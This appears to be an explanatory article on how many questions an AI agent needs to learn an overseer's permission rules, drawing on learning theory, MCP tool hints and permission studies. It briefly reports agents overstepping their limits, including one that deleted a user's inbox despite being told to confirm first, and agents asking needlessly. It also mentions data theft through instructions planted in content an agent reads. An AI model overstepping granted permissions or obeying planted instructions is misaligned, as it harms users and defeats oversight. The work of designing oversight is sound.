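# How many human queries are needed to pin down an AI system's permissible actions

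## What is being asked, and how questions are counted

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it send email, edit files, run code or buy things on someone's behalf. The usual way to find out which of those actions it may take on its own is to ask the people responsible. In learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how to recover a rule from examples and answers, the *query complexity* of a problem is the number of questions the best strategy needs in the worst case.

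This kind of counting goes back at least to 1943, when Robert Dorfman showed how the US authorities could test mixed blood samples from a large intake of recruits and find the few men with syphilis using far fewer tests than there were men. Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, treats each test as a question that a learner puts to a teacher who knows the answer, and lists "guessing game" and "active learning" among the many names for the same problem. With an AI agent, the teacher is a manager or a user, and the unknown is what that person would allow.

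### Why asking about every action fails

In the simplest arrangement, an agent stops to ask the user before each action. Claude Code, a programming agent, has a Manual mode in which, according to Anthropic, it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that this requires dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day and that users approved 97% of the prompts. Anthropic takes the approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. In August 2026, Claude Code began using a second model to review actions by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the share of tool calls with some human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, and gave the growing number of steps as one likely reason.

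Asking too rarely also does damage. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 4.2% of reports involved agents that took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without permission, and 1.2% involved agents that asked needlessly. To avoid both failures, an agent needs to know what its particular user permits. A general instruction to avoid harm cannot replace that knowledge because, as *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) points out, an agent can go well outside what its user authorised without harming anybody.

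Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give a reason to doubt that a developer could write one rule for everybody. A product-wide rule might let passport details go only to recognised airlines, which is wrong for the customer of a specialist travel agency and for the customer who never wants to share them. So the rule has to come from the user, but users are reluctant to write one. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decisions with themselves. This may have been sensible, since "delete something" covers an old draft as well as the accounts. The result suggests asking people about concrete actions and working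 out the rule from their answers.

Current models are good at applying written rules. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested three models on cases that a written policy decided. Their balanced accuracy, which gives each kind of decision equal weight, was between 97.3% and 100%. The same models did much worse when the user had left the boundary unstated. But a model that can apply a rule isn't necessarily bound by it. Fortune (2026) reported that Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence group, told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. More questions, however well chosen, would not have prevented that failure, which calls for enforcement in software.

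### Cases, rules and two kinds of question

Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up the generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, is a reasonable reading of the request, but deleting it permanently may not be. Pochampally uses this example to show that the user's words alone do not determine which actions are permitted. The unit of permission is therefore a *case*, which is a proposed action together with the circumstances that affect whether it is permitted.

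Software already describes actions roughly this way. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets each tool carry four yes/no hints: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside a closed environment. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the most common use of these hints today is for confirmation prompts.

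For a fuller example, take an office agent and ten yes/no features of any action it proposes:

- leaves the organisation
- deletes data
- cannot be undone
- spends money
- touches personal data
- touches production systems (the ones that customers or staff are using live)
- uses new credentials
- contacts a third party
- runs outside working hours
- changes the agent's own permissions

Ten yes-or-no features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each combination is one case. For example, emailing a customer list to a supplier at eleven at night has five yeses: it leaves the organisation, cannot be undone, touches personal data, contacts a third party and happens outside working hours.

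Ten questions, one per feature, are not always enough, because a manager may allow two features separately but not together. For example, a manager who lets the agent read customer records and send email has not thereby agreed to let it email customer records. Model Context Protocol cites a related security example, Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside. An agent with all three is open to data theft by anyone who can plant an instruction in something it reads.

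The ten features are a simplification. They omit, for example, whether the user requested the action. When Pochampally removed only the request, all ten models' willingness to act fell by at least 78 percentage points. Adding that feature would double the number of cases to 2,048. The description also has to be true, but a tool labeled read-only can still delete files.

The *overseer* is the person or group whose judgement decides what the agent may do, such as the office manager. A *permission rule* is a function that labels every case permitted or forbidden, for example "forbid whatever deletes data and cannot be undone, permit the rest". The *rule class* is the set of permission rules considered possible before anyone asks a question. It might contain only rules that each forbid every action with one particular feature. The *version space* is the set of rules in the class that are consistent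 with every answer so far. If the manager refuses an action whose only feature is "spends money", every rule that would permit that action is removed from the version space.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, described six kinds of query, two of which matter most here. A *membership query* is a yes-or-no question about a single case, such as whether the agent may email this list to the supplier tonight. An *equivalence query* is about a whole proposed rule, such as whether the agent may do anything except delete data or spend money. The overseer either agrees or gives a *counterexample*, a case that the rule labels wrongly, such as the agent widening its own permissions. People can plausibly answer membership queries, but it is harder to get answers to equivalence queries from them. Kanade, in *Learning with Membership and Equivalence Queries*, calls the all-knowing respondent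 that equivalence queries require a mathematical convenience.

### If the rule could be anything

If we assume nothing about the manager's rule, each of the 1,024 cases can be permitted or forbidden independently of the others, so the rule class contains 2¹⁰²⁴ rules. After the manager has answered membership queries about any 1,023 cases, two rules remain, which agree on those cases and differ on the last one. The earlier answers give no reason to prefer either rule, so the last query is still necessary, and the query complexity is exactly 1,024. At one minute per question, the manager would spend about seventeen hours answering, and each additional feature would double that time.

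Learning the rule exactly with fewer questions requires an assumption that links the cases, so that an answer about one gives information about another. Asking the questions in a better order or using a smarter agent cannot reduce the number. Examples of such assumptions are "if the agent may not do this during working hours, it may not do it at night" and "only three of the ten features matter to this manager". Each assumption removes rules from the class before the questioning starts, but if it is false of the actual manager, the questions end in a wrong rule or no rule.

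### The counting bound

How much can such an assumption save? There is a floor that depends only on the size of the class. Let the class contain N rules. A yes/no question splits the version space into the rules that predict a yes and the rules that predict a no. One of the two parts holds at least half the rules, and in the worst case the overseer's rule lies there. After one question at least N/2 rules can remain, after two at least N/4, and after q at least N/2^q. Only when a single rule remains is the matter settled, so 2^q must be at least N, and

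q ≥ log₂ N.

The same result follows from counting answers. There are at most 2^q possible strings of q yes/no answers. If there are more rules than strings, at least two rules produce the same string, and the questioner cannot tell them apart.

Choosing questions at random barely reduces the minimum number needed. *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* (2014) proves that a randomised questioner must still ask at least log₂ N − 1 membership queries, even if it needs to succeed only three times in four.

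For the office agent the floor moves a long way with the assumption:

| What the manager's rule could be | Rules in the class | Floor on yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, not yet known, forbids an action whenever it is present | 10 | 4 |
| A blocklist: any listed feature forbids the action | 1,024 | 10 |
| Any rule that depends on at most three of the ten features | 26,632 | 15 |
| Any rule in which an extra risk feature never turns a no into a yes | more than 2²⁵² | 253 |
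| Anything at all | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 1,024 |

The fourth row's common-sense assumption about risk sounds strong, but on its own it still leaves an overseer with hundreds of questions. Exactly 252 of the cases have five yeses and five noes. If a rule permits every case with fewer than five yeses and forbids every case with more, it can permit or forbid each of those 252 independently without breaking the assumption. That alone allows 2²⁵² different rules.

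The bound is only a minimum, and the number of questions needed can be far higher. Ten questions are enough for the blocklist, one for each case that has a single yes, because each answer shows whether that feature is on the list. If the manager instead objects to exactly one of the 1,024 combinations, there are again 1,024 possible rules and the minimum is again ten. But each "permitted" eliminates only the rule that forbids that combination, so it can take up to 1,023 questions to find the right one. Angluin proved this for any class of single-member sets, and showed that equivalence queries restricted to rules in the class do no better. The number of questions needed therefore depends on how the rules overlap, as well as on how many there are.

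The arithmetic above also assumes that each question has two possible answers. An equivalence query about the office agent has 1,025, because the overseer can either agree or give any one of the 1,024 cases as a counterexample. A single reply can therefore carry about ten times as much information as a yes or no, though whether it does depends on which counterexample the overseer gives.

### Exactly right, or right nearly always

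All these figures are for *exact identification*: the questioner must end with a rule that agrees with the overseer's on every case, without fail. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a weaker standard, now known as *probably approximately correct* learning. It weighs each case by how often it comes up. The error of a learned rule is the total probability of the cases it labels wrongly, and the requirement is

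Pr(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ε is the share of mistakes one will put up with and δ the chance one will accept of ending up with something worse. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the process must produce, at least 95 times in 100, a rule that is wrong on no more than 1% of the actions the agent actually proposes.

This standard can require far fewer questions when a few cases account for most of the work. If fifty cases make up 99% of an agent's work, asking about those fifty meets the standard however the agent labels the rest, with no assumption about the rule. If the work is instead spread evenly over all 1,024 cases and the rule is unrestricted, even allowing a 5% error takes more than 900 questions, because the agent can only guess at the cases it has not asked about and will get about half of them wrong.

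The weaker standard is awkward for permissions because it counts mistakes by frequency and ignores how much harm they do. Take again the manager who objects to just one combination. If the work is evenly spread, that case comes up about once in a thousand actions, so a rule that permits everything satisfies ε = 0.01 before anyone has asked a question. The forbidden case might be the one where the agent wipes a production database. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated, using its own model as the judge, that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. An agent with that mix of work could be wrong about every irreversible action and still pass at 1%. An overseer who adopts the approximate standard would do well to set ε separately for dangerous cases, or to require exactness there and tolerate some error elsewhere.

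### The assumption of truthful answers

Bshouty's "honest teacher" always reports the true label, and the survey deals with other teachers separately. The counting bound and every figure in the table likewise assume that the overseer has a definite rule, that the rule lies in the class, and that each answer states it correctly. People who approve prompts by reflex do not meet these assumptions. Elimination discards any rule that conflicts with an answer, so a single *false approval* (a yes to a case that the overseer's rule forbids) removes the correct rule from the version space, and later truthful answers cannot restore it.

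## Asking about one action at a time

Suppose each question is about a single case and the manager always answers truthfully. Comparing four kinds of rule shows what determines how many questions are needed.

### A list of forbidden features

The blocklist is the easy case. The agent asks about ten actions, each with a single risk feature. Every answer halves the version space, which is the most a yes/no question can guarantee. Testing several features together can reduce the number of questions when the blocklist is short. None of the ten questions depends on an earlier answer, so the manager could answer them all on a form.

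Some of these cases may be hard to construct. Angluin gives the example of X-rays of possible tumours, where a learning system may be unable to produce a realistic image that has only the features it wants to ask about. The office agent would struggle to ask about "contacts a third party" alone, because contacting a third party nearly always means that something leaves the organisation. It can instead ask first about an action in which something leaves the organisation but no third party is contacted. If the manager forbids that, the agent never needs to know about third parties. If the manager permits it, the agent asks about an action with both features, and the answer shows whether contacting a third party is allowed.

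Ten questions are enough only if the manager's rules are a blocklist of single features. A manager who forbids only a combination of features, such as emailing customer records, will answer "permitted" to every question about a single feature, and the agent will wrongly conclude that it may do anything.

### One forbidden combination

For the manager who objects to exactly one combination, finding it can take up to 1,023 questions. A more natural example uses supplier names instead of risk features. A company has 1,024 suppliers and does not want the agent to pay one of them because of a dispute. Learning that the agent may pay the stationer does not show whether it may pay the caterer.

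Angluin's proof uses an *adversary*, an imaginary respondent who puts off settling on a rule for as long as possible.

1. The respondent lists all 1,024 combinations. Any of them could be the forbidden one.
2. The agent asks about a combination. The respondent answers "permitted" and crosses that combination off the list.
3. While two or more combinations remain, the agent cannot safely name the forbidden one, because the respondent can still choose another.
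4. Each question removes at most one combination. After 1,022 questions at least two remain, so the agent needs a 1,023rd.

The respondent's answers are legitimate, though they may look like cheating, because an honest manager who objected only to any one of the combinations still on the list would have given the same answers. So whatever order the agent asks in, some honest manager's one prohibition is the last combination it reaches.

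The count rises to 1,024 if the manager might not object to any combination. After 1,023 answers of "permitted", the last combination could still be either forbidden or permitted. Assuming that at most one combination is forbidden therefore saves no questions in the worst case, although it cuts the number of possible rules from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 1,025.

Angluin's general lemma covers many other classes. Write Fᵢ for the set of cases that rule i forbids, and suppose the class contains N rules for which some fixed set C satisfies

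Fᵢ ∩ Fⱼ = C for every pair of different rules i and j.

In words, any two of the rules share exactly the prohibitions in C. Then identifying the rule takes at least N − 1 membership queries in the worst case. Suppose the adversary answers "forbidden" to any case in C and "permitted" to any case outside it. A "forbidden" answer eliminates no rules, because all N rules forbid every case in C. A "permitted" answer eliminates only rules that forbid the case, and there is at most one of these, because two would share a prohibition outside C. Each query therefore eliminates at most one rule.

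The single forbidden combination is the special case in which C is empty. The lemma also shows that knowing most of a manager's rule may not help with the rest. If the manager has written down twenty pages of prohibitions and left out one isolated prohibition, the twenty pages form C and the search for the missing one is as long as before. Angluin also states a reverse version of the lemma for a manager who forbids everything except one unknown combination. An agent can also need 1,023 questions to find that combination.

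Asking in a random order improves the average. With any fixed order, some manager's prohibition comes last, and the agent needs 1,023 questions to identify it. If the agent shuffles the cases first, the forbidden one is equally likely to be anywhere, so the expected number of questions is about 512 for every manager of this kind. An unlucky shuffle could still require 1,023. The chance of finding the prohibition within q questions is q/1,024, so the agent has about a one in ten chance with 100 questions and needs 973 for a 95% chance.

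### When extra risk never turns a no into a yes

A rule is *monotone* if adding a risk feature never makes a forbidden action permitted. Exact counts of monotone rules exist only up to nine features, but *Statistical Estimation of higher Dedekind Numbers* (Fihman, Van Hirtum and Plessl, 2026) estimates the number for ten features at about 8.93 × 10⁷⁸, or roughly 2²⁶². The counting bound therefore gives a minimum of 263 questions, slightly more than the 253 obtained by considering only cases with exactly five of the ten features.

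The actual worst case is 462. Gerbner, Imolay and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of a monotone Boolean function with k "reasons"*, attribute the result to two mathematicians of the 1960s. Korobkov proved that no strategy can guarantee fewer questions, and Hansel found one that never needs more. For n features the number is

C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) + C(n, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n and ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. With ten features this gives 252 + 210 = 462.

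The lower bound comes from a rule that permits every case with five or fewer risk features and forbids every case with six or more. Changing any single case with exactly five features from permitted to forbidden produces another monotone rule, since every case with more risk is already forbidden and every case with less is still permitted. The two rules differ only on that case, so the agent has to ask about it. The same reasoning applies to each case with exactly six features. The agent must therefore ask about all 252 cases with five features and all 210 with six, even if it guessed the rule correctly at the start.

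*Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) explains how Hansel's method keeps to that number. The method sorts the cases into *chains*, in which each case has one more feature than the case before. Along a chain, a monotone rule can switch from permitted to forbidden only once. The agent starts by asking about the shortest chains and uses the answers to settle most of the longer ones.

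Three features are enough to show the method. Call them D (deletes data), M (spends money) and L (leaves the organisation). Hansel's construction divides the eight cases into three chains:

- M, then D and M
- D, then D and L
- no features, then L, then M and L, then all three

The agent first asks about the four cases in the two short chains. Suppose the manager permits M alone and forbids D with L. Then an action with no features must be permitted, because it is less risky than M alone, and an action with all three must be forbidden, because it is riskier than D with L. Only L alone and M with L remain open in the long chain, so the agent asks six questions in total to settle eight cases.

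This works in general. In any three neighbouring cases in a chain, the third has two more features than the first, and the middle case has one of those two. The case with the other one instead belongs to a shorter chain, so the agent already knows its label. If that case is forbidden, the third case must be forbidden, and if it is permitted, the first case must be permitted. So three neighbours can't all be open, and since the open cases in a chain are always next to each other, at most two remain to ask about. Ten features give 252 chains. Of these, 42 contain a single case and need one question each, and the other 210 need at most two each, so the total is at most 42 + 420 = 462 questions.

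Assuming that the rule is monotone saves questions only if each question can depend on earlier answers. Gerbner and colleagues point out that the assumption doesn't shorten a fixed questionnaire. For any case the questionnaire omits, one monotone rule forbids exactly the cases with strictly more risk, and another forbids those cases and the omitted one. The two rules differ only on the omitted case, so the questionnaire can't distinguish them unless it includes all 1,024 cases.

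Answering 462 questions at a minute each would take nearly eight hours, and typical rules don't take many fewer questions than the worst one. Ersek Uyanık ran a different questioning method on all 7,828,354 monotone rules with six features and found that it needed an average of 27.9 questions, compared with 35 in the worst case for Hansel's method. There are 64 cases in all. According to the thesis, the main obstacle to using such methods with real decision-makers is the number and difficulty of the questions.

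Further assumptions bring the number down a long way:

- **Few reasons.** Gerbner and colleagues study monotone rules with a fixed number of "reasons", meaning smallest combinations that are enough to settle the answer. "Deletes data and cannot be undone" would be one reason to forbid an action. If the manager has exactly one reason, ten questions find it. The agent considers an action with all ten features and leaves out one feature at a time. If the action without a feature becomes permitted, that feature is part of the reason. With exactly two reasons, 20 questions are enough, and with exactly three, the general bound in the paper works out at 65.
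- **A ranking of the features.** If the manager can rank the features by seriousness, the agent can assume that swapping one for a worse one never turns a no into a yes. In Ersek Uyanık's tests with four criteria, a full ranking cut the possible rules from 168 to 27. One rule that had taken 11 questions took 6.
- **Grouping.** Kovalerchuk, Triantaphyllou and colleagues implemented Hansel's method and, according to Ersek Uyanık, arranged eleven criteria for breast cancer detection in two levels. Suppose the office manager can judge each of two groups of five features as "serious" or "not serious", and then decide from the two verdicts. Each group takes at most 20 questions and the final decision takes 3, for a total of 43. The drawback is that a ban requiring a serious feature from each group then covers every such pair.

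With either a single reason or an isolated prohibition, the manager has one of 1,024 combinations in mind. The only difference is that a reason also forbids everything riskier, so the agent can start from the riskiest action and work down. This reduces the number of questions from 1,023 to ten.

### A spending limit

Many permissions concern an amount. Suppose the manager's spending limit is a whole number of pounds from 0 to 1,000, which allows 1,001 possible rules. The agent first asks whether it may spend £501. The limit is between £501 and £1,000 if the answer is yes and between £0 and £500 if it is no, so either answer rules out about half the possibilities. Repeating this leaves at most 501, 251, 126, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1, so ten questions are enough. The counting bound also gives ten.

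An agent that asks for one pound more each time may need a thousand questions. Maass and Turan (1992) compare learners on the same kind of problem in *Lower Bound Methods and Separation Results for On-Line Learning Models*. Their learners propose whole rules rather than asking about single actions, but the arithmetic is the same. With n possible limits, a learner that always proposes the smallest limit consistent with the evidence needs up to n − 1 steps, while one that proposes a limit halfway between the largest known yes and the smallest known no needs about log₂ n.

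The agent that bisects needs few extra questions to find a limit more precisely. A limit in pence has 100,001 possible values but takes only 17 questions to find. The agent needs more questions when the limit depends on other circumstances. If each of the 512 combinations of the other nine features had its own unrelated limit in pounds, the agent would need ten questions for each, or 5,120 altogether.

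### How the counts compare

| What the manager's rule could be | Number of rules | log₂ of that number | Questions needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any listed feature forbids the action | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |
| Exactly one combination is forbidden | 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 |
| An extra risk feature never turns a no into a yes | about 8.93 × 10⁷⁸ | about 262.3 | 462 |
| A spending limit from £0 to £1,000 | 1,001 | about 9.97 | 10 |

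The number of questions depends far more on the structure of a class of rules than on its size. There are more than 10⁷⁵ times as many monotone rules as rules with a single forbidden combination, yet monotone rules take fewer than half as many questions. The agent can narrow down the rules quickly if it can find cases on which the remaining rules split fairly evenly, as it always can for a blocklist or a spending limit. If the rule has a single forbidden combination, every case separates only one rule from the rest.

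A rare, isolated prohibition therefore takes many questions to find by asking about cases. It is also easy to miss when the questions stop early, since an agent that has been told "permitted" five hundred times has no sign that it has missed one. But it may be the easiest kind for the manager to state, because "don't pay this supplier" is one short sentence. So it makes sense to invite the manager to volunteer exceptions, or to correct a proposed rule, before asking about a long list of cases.

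### Passwords and rules about sequences

The same difficulty appears when permission depends on what the agent has already done. A manager may allow an agent to read web pages and send email, but not to send email after reading an untrusted page. A *finite automaton* can express such a rule. It is a machine that reads a sequence of actions one at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the sequence based on the state it ends in.

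Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, mentions an argument "based on passwords" that membership queries alone cannot identify finite automata efficiently. Consider an automaton that accepts one ten-digit string of zeros and ones and rejects everything else. It needs twelve states: one at the start, one for each correct digit so far, and one that it enters after any mistake and never leaves. Each membership query tries one password. A rejection rules out only that string, so the search can take 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 queries.

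Efficient here means that the effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the automaton's size. A password of n digits needs only n + 2 states but can take up to 2ⁿ − 1 questions to find. With 40 digits, the automaton has 42 states and the learner may need about 1.1 trillion questions, which would take some 35,000 years at one per second. Telling the learner the number of states in advance does not help, because all passwords of a given length give automata of the same size.

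A permission rule can therefore be short to write down and still be practically impossible to find by asking about examples. Even a learner who knows that the manager's rule is simple needs some assumption about how forbidden sequences relate to one another. For example, the learner might assume that a sequence is forbidden only if it contains a forbidden pair of consecutive steps. With twenty kinds of step there are 400 such pairs, so the learner can find the rule with 400 questions.

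### Pricing the upkeep of access permissions

Organisations faced a version of this problem long before AI agents. Whenever a new employee or device arrives, an administrator has to decide what it may do and what others may do to it. *Quantifying Policy Administration Cost in an Active Learning Framework* (Zhang and Fong, 2024) measures the effort these decisions take by counting queries. It models the administrator as a learner trying to work out the complete table of who may do what to whom, including employees and devices that have yet to arrive.

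The administrator has two ways of learning about the table. A *connection query* is a membership query that asks whether one entity may exercise a particular right over another. Each one represents an act of deliberation, and the administrator's effort is measured by the number of these queries. A *hypothesis testing query* tests a whole policy and returns every mistake in it, much as an equivalence query returns a counterexample. It represents what the administrator learns from complaints, expert review and experience after releasing the policy. A third type of query introduces the next new entity and does not count toward the administrator's effort.

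Zhang and Fong compare two strategies for an organisation that sorts its entities into groups with identical permissions, known as protection domains. The *Tireless Learner* asks about every new entry in the table. It asks k(2i − 1) questions when the i-th entity arrives, where k is the number of rights, so after n arrivals it has asked kn² questions, one for each entry in the table. The groups save no deliberation, because the administrator works them out only after deciding every entry individually.

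The *Conservative Learner* assumes that each newcomer belongs to a group it already knows. It asks a few questions to choose the group, releases the policy, and creates a new group only if mistakes come back. With m groups, placing a newcomer takes at most m − 1 questions, and the total is at most

k + (n − 1)(m − 1).

For 1,000 devices, five rights and ten groups, the Tireless Learner asks 5,000,000 questions and the Conservative Learner asks at most 8,996. But by asking fewer questions, the Conservative Learner can make up to k(2n + 1)(m − 1) mistakes in the policies it releases, or about 90,000 in this example. It makes that many only if the last nine devices to arrive each reveal a new group. If each arrival is equally likely to come from any group, it takes about 29 devices on average for all ten groups to appear, after which the learner makes no mistakes.

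Zhang and Fong conclude that the effort needed to maintain a policy depends on the administrator's strategy as well as the kind of policy, and that the reduction in effort comes from educated guesses that are sometimes wrong. The same approach could suit an AI agent that keeps acquiring new tools. After asking two or three questions, the agent might decide that a new file store resembles one it already uses and apply the same permissions.

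The result is mathematical and assumes an idealised administrator who gives complete, truthful feedback without effort. It also counts a *grant error*, where the policy allows something it should refuse, the same as a *deny error*, where it refuses something it should allow. Zhang and Fong suggest treating the two differently in future work. The difference is large for an office agent, because a wrongly refused action usually leads to a complaint, while a wrongly granted one may delete records before anyone reports the mistake.

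## Asking the overseer to correct a whole proposed rule

In an equivalence query, the system proposes a complete rule, and the overseer either accepts it or names one case it gets wrong. Angluin lets the overseer choose any such case, so a method has to work even if every correction is the least useful one available.

People often answer this kind of question without reading a rule. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) describes the release of an AI model as such a question. A developer deploys the model, users flag bad responses, and the developer deploys a revised version. Angluin gives an older example, Shapiro's system from the early 1980s for debugging Prolog programs. The programmer reported a wrong result, and the system asked yes/no questions about individual facts until it found the faulty line.

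### Majority vote

If the agent may propose any rule it likes, one simple strategy works for every rule class:

1. List every rule in the version space.
2. For each case, count how many of those rules forbid it. The proposal forbids the case if more than half of them do, and permits it otherwise.
3. If the manager gives a counterexample, discard every rule that labels that case the way the proposal did, and start again with the rest.

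On every case, the proposal agrees with at least half of the remaining rules. Whichever case the manager picks, then, the correction eliminates at least half of them. Starting from N rules, at most N/2^k remain after k corrections. The manager's own rule always survives, so N/2^k can't fall below 1, and

k ≤ log₂ N.

The agent therefore needs at most log₂ N corrections, rounded down. When only one rule is left, it must be the right one.

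An agent that asks about single cases has to find one on which the remaining rules split evenly, and such a case may not exist. Proposing a whole rule avoids this problem. On a case where nearly all the remaining rules agree, the proposed rule gives the same answer as they do, so a correction there eliminates nearly all of them.

For the office agent, majority vote needs at most 14 corrections if the rule depends on no more than three of the ten features. If the agent assumes only that extra risk never turns a no into a yes, majority vote needs at most 262 corrections, compared with 462 questions about single cases. With no assumption at all, the bound is 1,024, so proposing whole rules doesn't reduce the number of queries in the worst case.

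These counts don't include the work of making and reading the proposals. Angluin notes that keeping an explicit list of the remaining rules is infeasible for most problems, and no computer could list 2²⁶² of them. The majority proposal can also be a different kind of rule from the manager's. If the manager has a blocklist, then at the start half of all possible blocklists forbid an action with one given risk feature, and three quarters forbid an action with two. The majority proposal therefore permits every action with one risk feature and forbids every action with two, which no single blocklist can do.

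Counting a tie as "forbid" fixes this. The agent then first proposes avoiding every action with any risk feature. Each correction is an action that the manager would have allowed, and the agent removes all of that action's features from the list. Ten corrections are always enough. Angluin's version of this method also covers lists of combinations up to a fixed size. There are 55 combinations of one or two features, so at most 55 corrections settle which of them the manager forbids. The agent is too cautious until the last correction, but it never proposes an action the manager forbids.

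### One hidden prohibition

The manager who objects to exactly one of 1,024 combinations was the worst case for questions about single actions, requiring up to 1,023 of them. An agent that proposes rules by majority vote needs one proposal. Only one of the 1,024 possible rules forbids any given combination, so the majority permits everything. When the agent proposes "everything is permitted", the manager can correct it only by naming the forbidden combination.

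The saving depends on the agent being free to propose "everything is permitted", which is outside the class because every rule in the class forbids exactly one combination. In the example of the company with 1,024 suppliers and a dispute with its caterer, an agent that may propose only rules from the class has to guess, for example, "pay everyone except the stationer". That rule is wrong about two suppliers, because it refuses the stationer and pays the caterer. The manager can truthfully reply that the agent may pay the stationer, which eliminates only one of the 1,024 rules, so the worst case is again 1,023 queries.

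Braverman and colleagues give reasons for keeping proposals inside the class anyway. Developers usually update a model within a fixed design, and a majority vote can produce something meaningless. If the unknown is a ranking, for example, the majority may put A above B, B above C and C above A. Meaningless votes are less of a problem for permissions, since any labelling of the cases is a usable rule.

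It also helps to use Angluin's *superset query*, in which the agent asks only whether its proposal covers everything in the unknown set, here everything the manager forbids. If the agent asks whether "pay everyone except the stationer" covers every prohibition, the manager can no longer answer with the stationer and has to name the caterer. So an agent looking for missing prohibitions should ask only for those, not for any mistake in its proposal.

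### Finding several forbidden combinations

A more realistic manager forbids an action if it has any of several combinations of features. Logicians call such a rule a *monotone DNF* (disjunctive normal form) formula. Angluin's method for learning these rules uses proposed rules to discover that a prohibition is missing and questions about single cases to identify it.

Suppose the manager forbids three things: deleting data irreversibly, sending personal data outside the organisation, and any change to the agent's own permissions. The agent begins by proposing that everything is permitted. The manager objects that it must not permanently wipe customer records from the live database at night. That action has five features, and the agent leaves them out one at a time:

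- Without "outside working hours", the action is still forbidden, so the agent drops that feature.
- Without "touches production systems", it is still forbidden, so that goes too.
- Without "touches personal data", it is still forbidden, so that goes as well.
- Without "cannot be undone", the manager permits it, so the agent keeps that feature.
- Without "deletes data", the manager permits it, so the agent keeps that feature too.

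The agent has found one complete prohibition and proposes "permit everything except irreversible deletion". The manager objects that this would allow emailing a customer list to a supplier at eleven at night. The agent asks five more questions and narrows the objection to sending personal data outside the organisation. The manager objects to the third proposal because the agent could create a new login with wider access for itself, and the agent needs two questions to narrow this case. The manager accepts the fourth proposal. In total, the agent has made four proposals and asked twelve questions about single actions.

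Each correction contains at least one prohibition that the agent has not yet found, and isolating it takes at most one membership query per feature. With m forbidden combinations and n features, the method uses at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. For three combinations and ten features, these limits are 4 equivalence queries and 30 membership queries. The best general bound for membership queries alone with exactly three combinations was 65. The agent doesn't need to know m in advance.

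An agent may need far more questions if the overseer only says whether a proposed rule is right, without correcting it. Angluin proves this with features that come in pairs. For example, with 40 features in 20 pairs, a manager might forbid every complete pair, plus one further combination that takes one feature from each pair. If the manager answers proposals with only "right" or "wrong", the agent may need 1,048,575 questions to find the extra combination. With corrections, it needs at most 22 proposals and 840 questions about single cases.

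All the proposals before the last one are too permissive. This does no harm if the manager reads and corrects each proposal before the agent acts on it. If the agent acts first and waits for complaints, each correction comes only after it has done something it shouldn't have, such as wiping the database in the example above. An agent that learns from deployment should therefore start with the strictest rule, as in the blocklist method, even though this can take more corrections.

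### Permissions that depend on earlier actions

When permission depends on what the agent has already done, finding the finite automaton that describes the rule can take an impractically large number of attempts with membership queries alone. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describes how Angluin's L* algorithm solves this by using both membership and equivalence queries.

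L* keeps a list of *histories*, which are sequences of actions that lead to different states, and a list of *continuations*, which are sequences that tell those states apart. Two histories count as the same state if the manager gives the same answers about both of them under every continuation on the list. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the empty history and the empty continuation.
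2. Extend each history by each possible action and ask about the result under every continuation. If an extended history behaves unlike all those on the list, add it. Repeat until no new ones turn up.
3. Treat each history on the list as a state, and propose the resulting automaton.
4. If the manager gives a counterexample, use it to find a new history and a new continuation, and go back to step 2.

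For example, an agent might have three kinds of action: reading an untrusted page, sending an email and opening an internal file. The manager permits each of them on its own, so the agent cannot yet distinguish them from the empty history and proposes that everything is permitted. The manager replies that reading an untrusted page and then sending an email is forbidden. Since sending an email is fine on its own, reading the page must lead to a different state. Step 2 then uncovers a third state, in which the agent has already broken the rule, and the agent's second proposal is correct. By then L* has asked about 17 sequences, six of which extend a sequence that the manager had already forbidden. An agent that assumes violations are permanent could skip those six.

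Long counterexamples need more care because the action that matters could be anywhere in them. *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning* credits Rivest and Schapire (1993) with an efficient way to find it. At any point in the sequence, the agent can replace the actions so far with the listed history that its proposal treats as equivalent, then ask the manager about the result. A replacement at the start changes nothing, so the manager's answer goes from the true label there to the proposal's wrong label at the end. Where the answer changes from one action to the next, the proposal has merged two different states. Binary search finds this place in about log₂ n questions for a sequence of n actions.

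For an automaton with m states and k types of action, the University of Oxford notes give a limit of m equivalence queries and

m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n

membership queries, where n is the length of the longest counterexample. With 5 states and 10 types of action, this is 5 proposals and 275 + 5 log₂ n questions about sequences. If no counterexample is longer than 32 actions, the total is 300 questions. A manager who hands over a log of 10,000 actions adds only about 14 questions for that log. Chase and Freitag (2019), in *Bounds in Query Learning*, obtain bounds that do not depend on the length of the counterexamples at all.

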